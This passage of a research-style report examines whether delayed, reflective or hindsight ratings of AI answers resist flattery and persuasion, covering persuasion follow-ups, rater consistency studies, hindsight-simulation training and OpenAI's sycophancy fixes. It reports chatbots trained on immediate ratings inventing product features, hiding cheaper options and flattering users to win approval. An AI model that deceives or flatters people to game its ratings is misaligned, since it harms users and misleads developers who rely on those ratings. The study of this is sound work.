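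The false memories didn't disappear, and people didn't lose confidence in them. In the group whose chatbot gave feedback, confidence in the false details rose from 1.02 to 1.12 on a scale from 0 to 3, while confidence in true memories fell from 2.26 to 2.16. Both changes are small, but there is no sign that the false details faded because they were false. People had no way to check whether the details were true, since they couldn't watch the video again and nobody they met during the week had seen it.

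### Should false beliefs fade faster?

The best argument for treating persistence as a sign of truth is that people keep running into evidence against their false beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes that a laptop's battery lasts all day will learn otherwise by mid-afternoon, whereas if the belief were true, each day's use would confirm it. Over time, people should drop false beliefs and keep true ones, even if both were equally convincing at first.

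This is sound reasoning, but it depends on how often people meet evidence against the belief and whether they accept it. Suppose that people keep 80% of their new beliefs each month after ordinary forgetting, and that there is also a monthly chance, c, that convincing evidence makes them drop a belief:

share left after t months = (0.8 × (1 − c))^t

The table applies this invented model to a set of new beliefs, half true and half false, after three months.

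| Chance per month of meeting convincing evidence against the belief | True beliefs left | False beliefs left | Share of surviving beliefs that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% if it is false, none if it is true | 51% | 18% | 74% |
| 2% if it is false, none if it is true | 51% | 48% | 52% |
| 30% if it is true, none if it is false | 18% | 51% | 26% |

The first row resembles beliefs about a laptop's battery or a recipe, which people check just by using the product. Here, lasting is evidence of truth, though a quarter of the surviving beliefs are still false. The second row is closer to beliefs about who killed Kennedy or what a road charge would do in a city that never introduces one. Such beliefs get almost no feedback, so the fact that they last is little evidence that they are true.

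In the third row, people keep seeing evidence that is convincing but misleading. Accurate beliefs then fade faster, as may have happened in the vaccine trial if friends told parents frightening stories about side effects. The beliefs that last are generally the ones a person's surroundings support, and these are often but not reliably true.

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether false AI persuasion fades faster than true AI persuasion. Among the closest studies, Costello and colleagues compared persuasion for and against false theories, but took their last ratings in the same session. Chan and colleagues waited a week, but had no group in which a chatbot persuaded people of something true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has fact-checked conversations, a follow-up several months later, and public data, so researchers could use it to compare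 how long accurate and inaccurate persuasion lasted. But an average effect of only 1.9 points remained at the follow-up, so even a large difference would be hard to detect.

A quiz would be a more practical way to run the test, because being wrong about trivia for two weeks harms nobody. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) already built most of the necessary setup in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Their participants answered ten questions, with bonuses for the most accurate, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person tried to influence their answers. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Claude made people more accurate when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones, and it had a larger effect than the human persuaders in both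 cases.

The researchers told participants the correct trivia answers at the end of the session. If they instead waited two weeks and repeated the questions before giving the answers, they could see whether right answers outlast wrong ones in the same people. The quiz also included forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer on a date two weeks away. People can learn the outcomes of those forecasts during the two weeks, so comparing them with the trivia would show how much of any difference in how long right and wrong answers last comes from feedback.

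## Rating again after a delay or after reflection

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that a persuasion effect of 12.9 points shrank to 1.9 over about ten months. Developers might therefore get more accurate ratings by asking for them later, but only if whatever inflated the rating fades faster than the reader's appreciation of what was good about the answer, and if later ratings aren't too erratic to use.

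### When a delay puts two answers in the right order

A simple model treats a rating as the sum of three parts:

rating at time t = quality + push × retention at t + noise at t

Quality is the rating a reader would give the answer if she judged it only on its merits. Push is how much the answer raises its immediate rating in other ways, for example by flattering the reader or making her expect too much of a laptop. Retention is the share of that push still present at time t, so it starts at 100%. Noise is chance variation from things like a bad mood or a careless click.

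Suppose answer A is better than answer B, but B has more push. Leaving noise aside, A gets the higher rating when:

quality of A + push of A × retention > quality of B + push of B × retention

Rearranging this gives the condition for A to come out ahead:

retention < (quality of A − quality of B) / (push of B − push of A)

For example, with invented numbers, if A has quality 6 and no push, and B has quality 5 and a push of 2, retention must fall below (6 − 5) / (2 − 0), or 50%, for A to be rated higher.

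| Retention | Rating of A | Rating of B | Higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 7 | B |
| 50% | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 40% | 6 | 5.8 | A |
| 0% | 6 | 5 | A |

If the push lasts as well as the corrections of conspiracy theories did, B will still win 7 to 6 two months later.

Waiting can help only when B's advantage in push is larger than A's advantage in quality, because otherwise A wins immediately. If flattery adds about 9% to a rating, as *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found, a delay can help an honest answer that is slightly better than its flattering rival, but one that is 20% better would win without a delay. If both answers have the same push, the push cancels out and waiting doesn't change which answer wins.

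### What noise does to the comparison

Real ratings scatter around these averages. Suppose the scatter of a single rating has a standard deviation of 1 immediately and 2 after a month, because people remember the answer less well. If the errors in the two ratings are independent and follow a normal distribution, the share of single comparisons that A wins is:

Φ(A's lead / (√2 × standard deviation of one rating))

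Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. In immediate ratings, A trails by one point and wins Φ(−1/1.41), or 24% of comparisons, so the ratings favor the wrong output. If 40% of the push remains after a month, A leads by 0.2 points and wins Φ(0.2/2.83), or 53%, which gives almost no signal about which output is better.

The extra noise is only part of the cause. If the standard deviation had stayed at 1, A would still have won only 56% of comparisons, because the remaining push offsets most of the difference in quality. With no remaining push and no extra noise, A would have won 76%.

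Averaging over many raters removes noise but leaves the push in place:

| People who rate both answers | Chance that A's average is higher immediately | Chance after a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 53% |
| 10 | 1% | 59% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 76% |
| 500 | Almost zero | 94% |

Collecting a larger number of immediate ratings therefore makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. The developer needs delayed ratings from hundreds of people to identify the right one.

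Training on noisy comparisons is also risky. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on human comparisons of AI answers after randomly swapping the winner and loser in some of them. With half the labels swapped, using the reward model to choose the best of up to 64 answers was no better than choosing at random. The reward model's scores still rose, so a developer watching them would have seen apparent progress. If every delayed comparison were like the one between A and B, 47% of the labels would be wrong, close to the half that Wu swapped. Training on the immediate comparisons would be worse, because 76% of the labels would be wrong and the reward model would learn to prefer B.

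### When the good reasons fade too

The model so far assumes that quality stays fully visible, but a reader can forget why an answer was good. Suppose answer A tells a student that the laptop she wants can't run her editing software, and explains why. Of its six points, four are for things she would notice at a glance, and two come from understanding the explanation. If only 40% of that understanding and 40% of B's push remain after a month, the ratings are:

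A: 4 + 2 × 0.4 = 4.8

B: 5 + 2 × 0.4 = 5.8

B leads by one point, as it did at the start. With these numbers, A wins only if the share of the understanding that remains is more than 50 percentage points higher than the share of the push that remains. If 40% of the push remains, more than 90% of the understanding must remain too. After a delay, the student can therefore underrate a sound but unwelcome correction, because she remembers that the answer disappointed her but not that it was right.

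Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis suggests that this is a real danger, since memory for a message's content faded more than agreement with it. But people can also remember a judgment after forgetting the reasons for it. If the student decided at the time that the correction had saved her money, she may still rate it highly after forgetting the technical details.

A developer can remind a rater of the explanation by showing her the answer again, but she will also see the flattery and confident prose again. In the persuasion follow-ups, people gave their opinions again without rereading the conversation, so the retention figures are a better guide to ratings from memory than to ratings after rereading. A flattering answer might regain most of its influence each time someone rereads it, even months later.

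### How consistent people are when they judge again

Test–retest reliability is how consistently a person judges the same thing when asked twice. Researchers rarely measure it for the human labels used to train and test language systems. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports that few of the practitioners interviewed measured it, and that the field has no agreed interval between the two judgements.

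*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one of the few tests on current AI answers. Participants compared two answers to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote both answers in each pair. Three days later, ten participants saw 75 of the pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Consistency was 74% for pairs where they had originally found one answer much better and 59% for pairs where they had found it slightly better, but a gap that size could be chance in such a small sample.

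Suppose each person has a settled preference for every pair, and each judgement has a one-in-five chance of missing it. Two judgements then match if both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

By this calculation, 68% consistency means that a fifth of the immediate judgements and a fifth of the later ones were wrong. Low consistency doesn't mean that the later judgement was worse.

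Other kinds of judgement give similar figures over longer intervals. In their own experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 people label texts in four ways, for example as offensive or not, and label them again two weeks later. The labels matched 74% of the time. Individual consistency ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few careless people don't explain the result. However, the researchers chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and easier texts would probably have produced more stable labels.

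In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had 22 people judge whether texts were hateful, then judge them again two to eight weeks later. They found almost the same consistency, 74.5%. The majority verdict was the same both times for 88% of texts. As in the worked example, pooling people's judgements removes much of the noise.

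Some judgements change much less than others when people repeat them after a delay. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the work five weeks to ten months later. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the expert's consistency was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had invented the labels. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), judgements of images repeated after five months correlated at 0.79 with the originals, higher than the correlation between different people's judgements.

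It isn't clear that noise keeps growing with time, let alone that it doubles in a month. *Consistency is Key* cites two studies in which people became less consistent as the interval grew, one covering minutes to days and the other one week to one month. But someone who judges an item again after ten minutes may remember the first answer, which makes early consistency look better than it is. In the hate-speech study, consistency did not decline further between two and eight weeks, though there were few data points. The noise after a month could therefore be not much larger than at the start, and the worked example may overstate how noisy delayed ratings are.

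A second judgement can be better than the first. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were and barely agreed with each other. When two of them scored a subset again, their new scores correlated at 0.68, higher than the correlation between either person's own first and second scores (0.58 and 0.42). Some of that improvement was to be expected because the subset included texts whose first scores had differed by more than 50 points, and extreme disagreements tend to shrink when people answer again.

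Large swings in a person's ratings can have different causes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at people who had scored an identical AI reply more than once on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers think the first person had no real opinion about the greeting. They think the second could reasonably see the reply as either balanced or evasive, and scored it according to which view came to mind. They picked out cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, so these examples don't show how often such swings happen.

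If people build a preference from whatever is on their mind, what an answer emphasizes can raise its rating. A laptop recommendation that dwells on the screen will leave the reader thinking about the screen. A week later she may think about the price instead, and her rating may change although she has learned nothing new. Test–retest studies can't detect this effect unless they also record which kinds of answers are rated higher or lower the second time.

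### The same AI answers two days later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether people's immediate ratings change later in ordinary use. Eight people used a browser extension for two weeks. After they talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about subjects such as homework, shopping or travel, the extension asked them to rate the answer on five-point scales. When a related email later appeared in their Gmail, the extension showed them the conversation again and asked for a new rating. They rated 71 conversations both times, on average 44 hours apart.

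| Quality | Ratings that fell | Ratings that rose | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 36 | 18 | −0.32 | Over 0.1 |
| Trust | 32 | 8 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 20 | 3 | −0.28 | Over 0.1 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 0 | 15 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

People judged the answers less favourably the second time on every measure, but the evidence is thin. Only the change in trust was statistically significant, and with five comparisons, one significant result could easily be due to chance. The follow-up also asked people whether they would now rate the conversation differently, which may have encouraged them to find fault.

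Even if the drop is real, it doesn't show that the later ratings separate good answers from bad ones any better. If every answer's rating falls by 0.4 points, the ranking stays the same. The study would have needed to show that ratings fell further for misleading or flattering answers than for sound ones, and it had no independent measure of which answers were misleading or flattering.

The study also cannot separate the effect of time from the effects of other things that happened during those two days. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then got new information when one of them said the policy no longer existed. Another thought further about the same answers, and said the repeated surveys had made them notice how affirming the chatbot was. A third raised the ratings for a conversation about a school project and credited "more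 time to sit with it", but had also read several papers in between. The researchers attribute the revisions more to checking and reconstructing what had happened than to the passage of time alone.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) used a longer interval and a control group, but measured something narrower. Right after a session with a chatbot, 62% of people reported a sudden insight, compared with 19% of a control group who used an app without the chatbot. Among those who answered a week later, the figures were 56% and 23%. The gap shrank from about 42 points to 33, so most of this favourable impression lasted the week, unless the more satisfied people were more likely to reply.

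No published study appears to have had people rate the same AI answers immediately and again several weeks later. Ratings of a chatbot over several sessions can't replace such a study. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as slightly more competent from one session to the next, but each session gave them something new to judge.

Such a study could start with pairs of answers that give the same advice, one plainly and one with flattery. The researchers would randomly assign people to rate the answers right away, to write down objections first and then rate them, or to rate them a month later. Half of the people who wait a month would reread the answers before rating them. Comparing how much higher each group rates the flattering version would separate the effects of time, thought and rereading. The advice would have to be about something participants couldn't easily check during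 the month.

### Thinking again without waiting

Developers could also ask people to think harder before rating, which takes minutes instead of weeks. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people rated how ready AI-written plans and drafts were, then had a chance to revise their ratings. Those who received a prompt about assumptions revised more often than those who received no prompt, though the effect was small. The measure counted changes in either direction, so it doesn't show whether the ratings improved.

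Other experiments suggest that reflection tends to make people view AI outputs less favourably. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people trusted an AI's suggestions less after answering reflective questions about them, although the questions had no significant effect on how reliable they thought the system was. In *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2025), the system asked some students to write a reflection, which they could leave blank, before they got an AI programming hint. These students were satisfied with 54% of the hints, compared with 61% in the control group. The researchers describe the relationship as weak, and the students may simply have resented the extra step. As with the drop after two days, lower ratings are useful only if they fall more for bad answers than for good ones.

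Slowing the AI down gives readers more time to think during the conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested a version of the AI that wrote at a human debater's speed and produced about as much text. Its persuasion effect was 4.2 points smaller than the normal version's, and people rated both its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. But it also made only a third as many factual claims, so the lower ratings could come from people having more time to question each claim or from getting less information.

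Spending longer on a comparison doesn't seem to make it more reliable. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse movements to track how people read two AI answers before choosing one. Annotators agreed less on comparisons they spent longer reading, probably because close calls take longer. They agreed more when they reread an answer, but they mostly reread the one they ended up choosing, so they may have been confirming a choice they had already made.

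Asking people for reasons can also fail because they may defend an answer they didn't choose. In another experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice. In 200 cases, the page asking for the explanation showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person had chosen an answer that traced the name "morning star" to Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

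Nobody swaps answers in normal rating work, and people who could still see both answers would surely have noticed the swap more often. Still, the result shows that people can write a plausible reason for a preference they never had, so a written reason is weak evidence of careful judgement. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which people went on to favour the option they had been tricked into defending. Asking for reasons after a rating might therefore strengthen the preference the person has just stated. Wu suggests having people state what they are looking for before they choose, which at least keeps them from taking their criteria from the answer.

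Readers also can't learn missing facts by reflecting. In the simulated shop that Liang and colleagues built, a model trained on immediate ratings told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when neither did. A careful customer might wonder why the chatbot had mentioned no drawbacks, but she couldn't learn the resolution by thinking about the answer or returning to it a month later. She would have to check the specifications or turn the product on.

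## Rating after the outcome is known

Hindsight ratings give developers information that waiting and reflection can't, but they are hard to collect. Training takes thousands of ratings, and developers can't have thousands of people buy televisions, let alone follow bad medical advice, to rate the results. Liang and colleagues suggest simulating the outcome instead. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), an AI model predicts the likely outcome, and the rater sees this prediction before rating.

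### The forecast inside an immediate rating

The method starts from the idea that advice is only as good as what happens to the person who acts on it. Their total benefit from a decision, U, is:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ measures how well things go in the first period (say, the first month), r₁ in the second, and so on. The number γ is a little below 1, so later periods count for less.

A rater who hasn't acted on the advice yet can't observe U. She can only average over the possibilities, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. Liang and colleagues call the result the foresight value:

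foresight value = sum over possibilities of (rater's probability × U in that case)

The hindsight value replaces her probabilities with those of a simulator that predicts outcomes:

hindsight value = sum over possibilities of (simulator's probability × U in that case)

The chatbot's words can change the rater's probabilities. They can't change the simulator's, provided that the simulator never reads the conversation.

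Suppose two chatbots each recommend a laptop to a student. A battery that lasts all day is worth 1 to her, and one that doesn't is worth −1. The first recommends a laptop whose battery has a 30% chance of lasting all day but convinces her that the chance is 90%. The second recommends one with an 80% chance and tells her so.

| | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Student's probability that the battery lasts | 90% | 80% |
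| Foresight value | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| True probability | 30% | 80% |
| Hindsight value, accurate simulator | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Inaccurate simulator's probability | 45% | 65% |
| Hindsight value, inaccurate simulator | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The dishonest chatbot gets higher ratings than the honest one in foresight but lower ratings in hindsight, even when the simulator is very inaccurate. An inaccurate simulator can still do harm, though. If it badly overrates one laptop's battery, training will teach the chatbot to push that laptop.

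How much of the outcome the rater needs to see depends on how long the consequences last. Liang and colleagues prove that if she sees everything up to period N, her estimate of the difference between two pieces of advice is off by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest possible r − lowest possible r) / (1 − γ)

Suppose γ is 0.9 per month and r runs from 0 to 1, so the largest possible total is 10. With N = 12 the error can be as large as 2.5, and with N = 36 it is at most 0.2. A month may be plenty of time to judge a laptop battery, but it is too short to learn much about a choice of pension. When the researchers extend this result to people's choices between two outcomes, they also assume that the rater judges what she sees correctly, apart from random errors.

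### Training on simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that give advice. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and also simulated the outcomes. Training went through five steps:

1. **Advice.** A customer who needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, asks a shop's chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see their features and the customer can't.
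2. **Decision.** The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. **Simulated outcome.** The simulator reports how the purchase turned out, for instance whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. **Rating.** The customer compares the service with that of a second shop and picks the better one.
5. **Update.** Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of advice that customers preferred.

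Training on immediate ratings skips the third step. The researchers compared the two versions in three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants, and every option had a price and eight features. The chatbot's information left out some features, so it could either admit that it didn't know or make something up.

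They scored true utility as follows:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid

A customer who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when another one cost $1,438 would score 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. The table shows the final results in the shopping setting for Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO trains the chatbot against a reward model, while DPO trains it directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

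| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO on hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO on immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO on hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. They would have been better off buying nothing, yet most of them gave the chatbot five stars out of five. A developer who looked only at satisfaction would have chosen this chatbot over all the others.

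Hindsight training raised true utility above zero, to 0.18, but that is still poor, since a customer who buys the cheapest suitable product scores 1. The results for restaurants and courses followed the same pattern.

The researchers also tested a weaker simulator by replacing the large model with the same small one they were training as the chatbot. True utility under PPO fell from 0.18 to 0.12. Having no simulator at all reduced it far more, as the theory predicts.

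Hindsight training on shopping data apparently also made a Llama-3-8B model somewhat more truthful about other things. On a set of tests for made-up information, the model averaged 44% before any of this training, 43% after training on immediate ratings and 50% after hindsight training.

A weakness of hindsight ratings is that a rater sees how her own choice turned out, but not a better option that the chatbot kept from her. In one of the researchers' examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight told her that only the $950 model had them, although the $770 model did too. She bought the $950 model, and it had adjustable racks, so she had no reason to complain.

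### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers then replaced the simulated customers with 200 people in the US, recruited online. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people talked with a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten with one trained on hindsight ratings. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B.

Participants asked the chatbot about a requirement they had to meet, decided whether to buy the product, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers kept or returned the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

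| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings showed no clear difference between the two chatbots. The gap was 0.05 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.3, by a rough calculation from the published figures. The hindsight ratings differed by more than a point, in the right direction.

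People's immediate ratings tracked true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, but the researchers found no significant relationship for the other chatbot. Immediate ratings may therefore be fairly informative while a chatbot is honest, but lose their value once training has taught it to exploit them.

The study's design made the second ratings likely to agree with true utility. Participants gave those ratings just after learning whether the product met the requirement, and that fact largely determined true utility. Participants also had no money at stake and were shopping for features the researchers had chosen. Real customers might forgive a missing feature or care about something the simulator didn't include.

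The models also wrote their replies in advance, and participants could only pick from a few fixed questions, so a suspicious shopper couldn't press for details. Both models were small. A more capable model might be more honest to begin with, or it might mislead people in ways that are harder to catch.

The study also doesn't show how waiting affects ratings, because it varied what people knew but hardly varied how much time had passed. The median session lasted just under five minutes, so participants gave their hindsight ratings only minutes after their immediate ones. In ordinary life, people learn outcomes as time passes. A student who rates a laptop recommendation after a month knows how long the battery lasts, but she may have forgotten what the chatbot told her, or may blame the manufacturer instead of the chatbot for a poor battery.

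The training results also depend on the assumption that a language model rates service much as people do. Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of shops, and the model agreed with the majority every time. That is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only about three-quarters of the time could also match it on all ten pairs.

### What OpenAI changed after GPT-4o

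OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up data, which were immediate ratings from real users. OpenAI believes that these ratings, along with the update's other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. So the problem was partly the weight given to immediate ratings and partly that OpenAI's pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy.

OpenAI withdrew the update and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. In May 2025, it also committed to blocking a model's release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good, and to adding sycophancy tests to its approval process. It planned to let some users try new models early and comment on them directly. The new approval process gives immediate ratings less weight in release decisions, but it doesn't make the ratings more accurate.

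In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It didn't explain how the new measures work, but it said it pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly.

A return visit happens later than a thumbs-up, but it isn't a hindsight rating, because people may come back whether or not the advice worked. They may enjoy being agreed with, or they may need more help because the advice failed. For example, the student whose battery died at lunchtime may ask the same chatbot which charger to buy.

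OpenAI targeted sycophancy directly in GPT-5, also released in August 2025. According to a passage of the system card quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations like those in the real product, then used the scores as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant progress in reducing sycophancy. This approach doesn't need users to report back, so it takes little time or money. But it works only for faults that show in the text. A grader can detect gushing praise, but without the facts it can't distinguish a calmly stated false claim about a battery from a true one.

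In October 2025 OpenAI updated the model again, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the work cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%, and it introduces new tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. This approach uses experts' judgement of what is good for users in place of the users' own ratings. None of these changes involves asking people to rate an answer after they have acted on it.

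### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

Ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings sometimes include hindsight by accident, because people return to a conversation to report what happened. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated this way.

The researchers used a Claude model to look for three ways a conversation might lead someone astray. The AI could distort the user's picture of reality, for example by agreeing that the neighbours are spying on them. It could make a moral judgement for the user, such as whether a partner is abusive, or take over a personal decision, for instance by writing every message the user sends to someone they are dating. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript usually doesn't show whether any harm followed.

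Sometimes it does, though, and the researchers looked at those conversations separately. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings in those conversations with the average for all rated conversations.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
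| Signs that the user had made a moral judgement that wasn't their own | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

People in the last group had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and then regretted sending it. Some wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

The groups in the table are made up of different conversations, each with a single rating for the whole exchange, so the table can't show whether the same people liked the advice at first and disliked it once they had followed it. The comparison is also partly circular, because the model often identified the last two groups by the regret that users expressed, and someone who has just written that they regret taking advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Users who sent the message and were glad they did don't appear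 in those groups.

Such reports are also rare. In a separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, about one in 5,500 showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues regard this as a minimum, since many people who regret a decision never return to tell the chatbot. A developer who waits for users to report outcomes unprompted will get very few reports, mostly from people who are upset.

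The users who had adopted false beliefs are more worrying for hindsight ratings. Some had acted on those beliefs by ending relationships, cancelling subscriptions or sending confrontational messages, and some had lost money or become isolated. Most still held their beliefs after living through the outcome, and their conversations got more approval than average. A person who thinks that his colleagues are plotting against him can accuse them and then take their coldness as proof that he was right. He gets no correction like the one in Liang and colleagues' shop, where the simulator told the customer that the television didn't have 8K resolution.

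Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favor disempowering replies, as users appeared to. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly to choose among them. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as the replies in general, so the reward model neither favored disempowering answers nor selected against them.

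### Personal advice, two to three weeks later

Researchers can contact everyone instead of relying on the users who happen to come back. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the trial, 2,302 people talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either a problem with their health, career or relationships or, in the control group, their hobbies. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

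By then, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the control group, whose conversations also contained suggestions. People were about as likely to follow advice when it was more consequential or harder to reverse. However, *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which people seldom took moral advice from an AI that justified it badly.

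Well-being was a single score combining ten questionnaires. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, relative to where each had started (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). Two to three weeks later, the gap was 0.02, and the interval included zero (−0.07 to 0.04).

The immediate measurement therefore made the advice look harmful, probably because talking about a hobby is more pleasant than talking about a bad marriage. An honest conversation about something painful may get a low immediate rating for reasons that don't last, which is the opposite of the problem with flattery. In this trial, however, people who got the advice were no better off on average at the later measurement than people who chatted about their hobbies.

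In the second survey, the researchers asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it scored about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and their well-being had also improved more since the start of the trial. Without a control group, these results would look like good evidence that the advice worked.

But in the control group, people who had followed a suggestion about their hobbies also rated it about a point higher, and their well-being had improved at least as much. Perhaps doing almost anything a chatbot suggests is good for people, or perhaps people whose lives are already improving are more likely to try a suggestion. A person who took the advice and now feels better can't tell which is true, because she doesn't know how she would have felt without it.

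Comparing two randomly assigned versions of the chatbot avoids this problem. One version had participants' personal details and survey answers, and the other didn't. Participants whose chatbot had this information were slightly more likely to follow its advice (78% against 74%), and after two to three weeks their well-being was 0.05 higher (0.01 to 0.08). The difference is small, and no individual user could have noticed it, but the chatbot's access to this information is a plausible cause.

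The trial can't show how people rate bad advice after following it. A filter removed potentially harmful replies (0.09% of the chatbot's messages) before anyone saw them. Participants also had only one conversation and self-reported whether they had followed the advice.

### Developers who thought they were faster

People can misjudge even how long their work took. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a randomised trial titled *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools.

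Beforehand, participants expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterward, they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Although they had collectively experienced the outcome dozens of times, their average estimate moved only four percentage points toward the correct answer, which was 43 points from their initial estimate.

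These programmers were experts judging their own work, and nobody flattered them or hid how long the work took. But each did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they couldn't know how long the same task would have taken the other way, and therefore whether the AI had saved time. The customer who bought the $950 dishwasher and the people who felt better after taking advice also couldn't observe what would have happened otherwise, although an owner can check a simple fact such as whether a television has 8K resolution.

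Liang and colleagues' proof assumes that raters correctly judge the outcomes they see, apart from random errors. But the programmers' errors favoured the AI on average, and averaging over more programmers wouldn't have removed that bias.

The slowdown finding is out of date. In February 2026, METR reported on a second experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and some declined to take part. It concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than a year earlier, and that measuring the speedup would require a different kind of experiment. Programmers who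 say today that AI saves them time may well be right, but the first trial is a good reason not to rely on their estimates of how much.

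## Choosing when to collect ratings

METR's programmers misjudged their own speed even after finishing the work, so seeing an outcome doesn't guarantee an accurate rating. Waiting for one also takes time and money. Before deciding to wait, an evaluator can ask three questions about the output:

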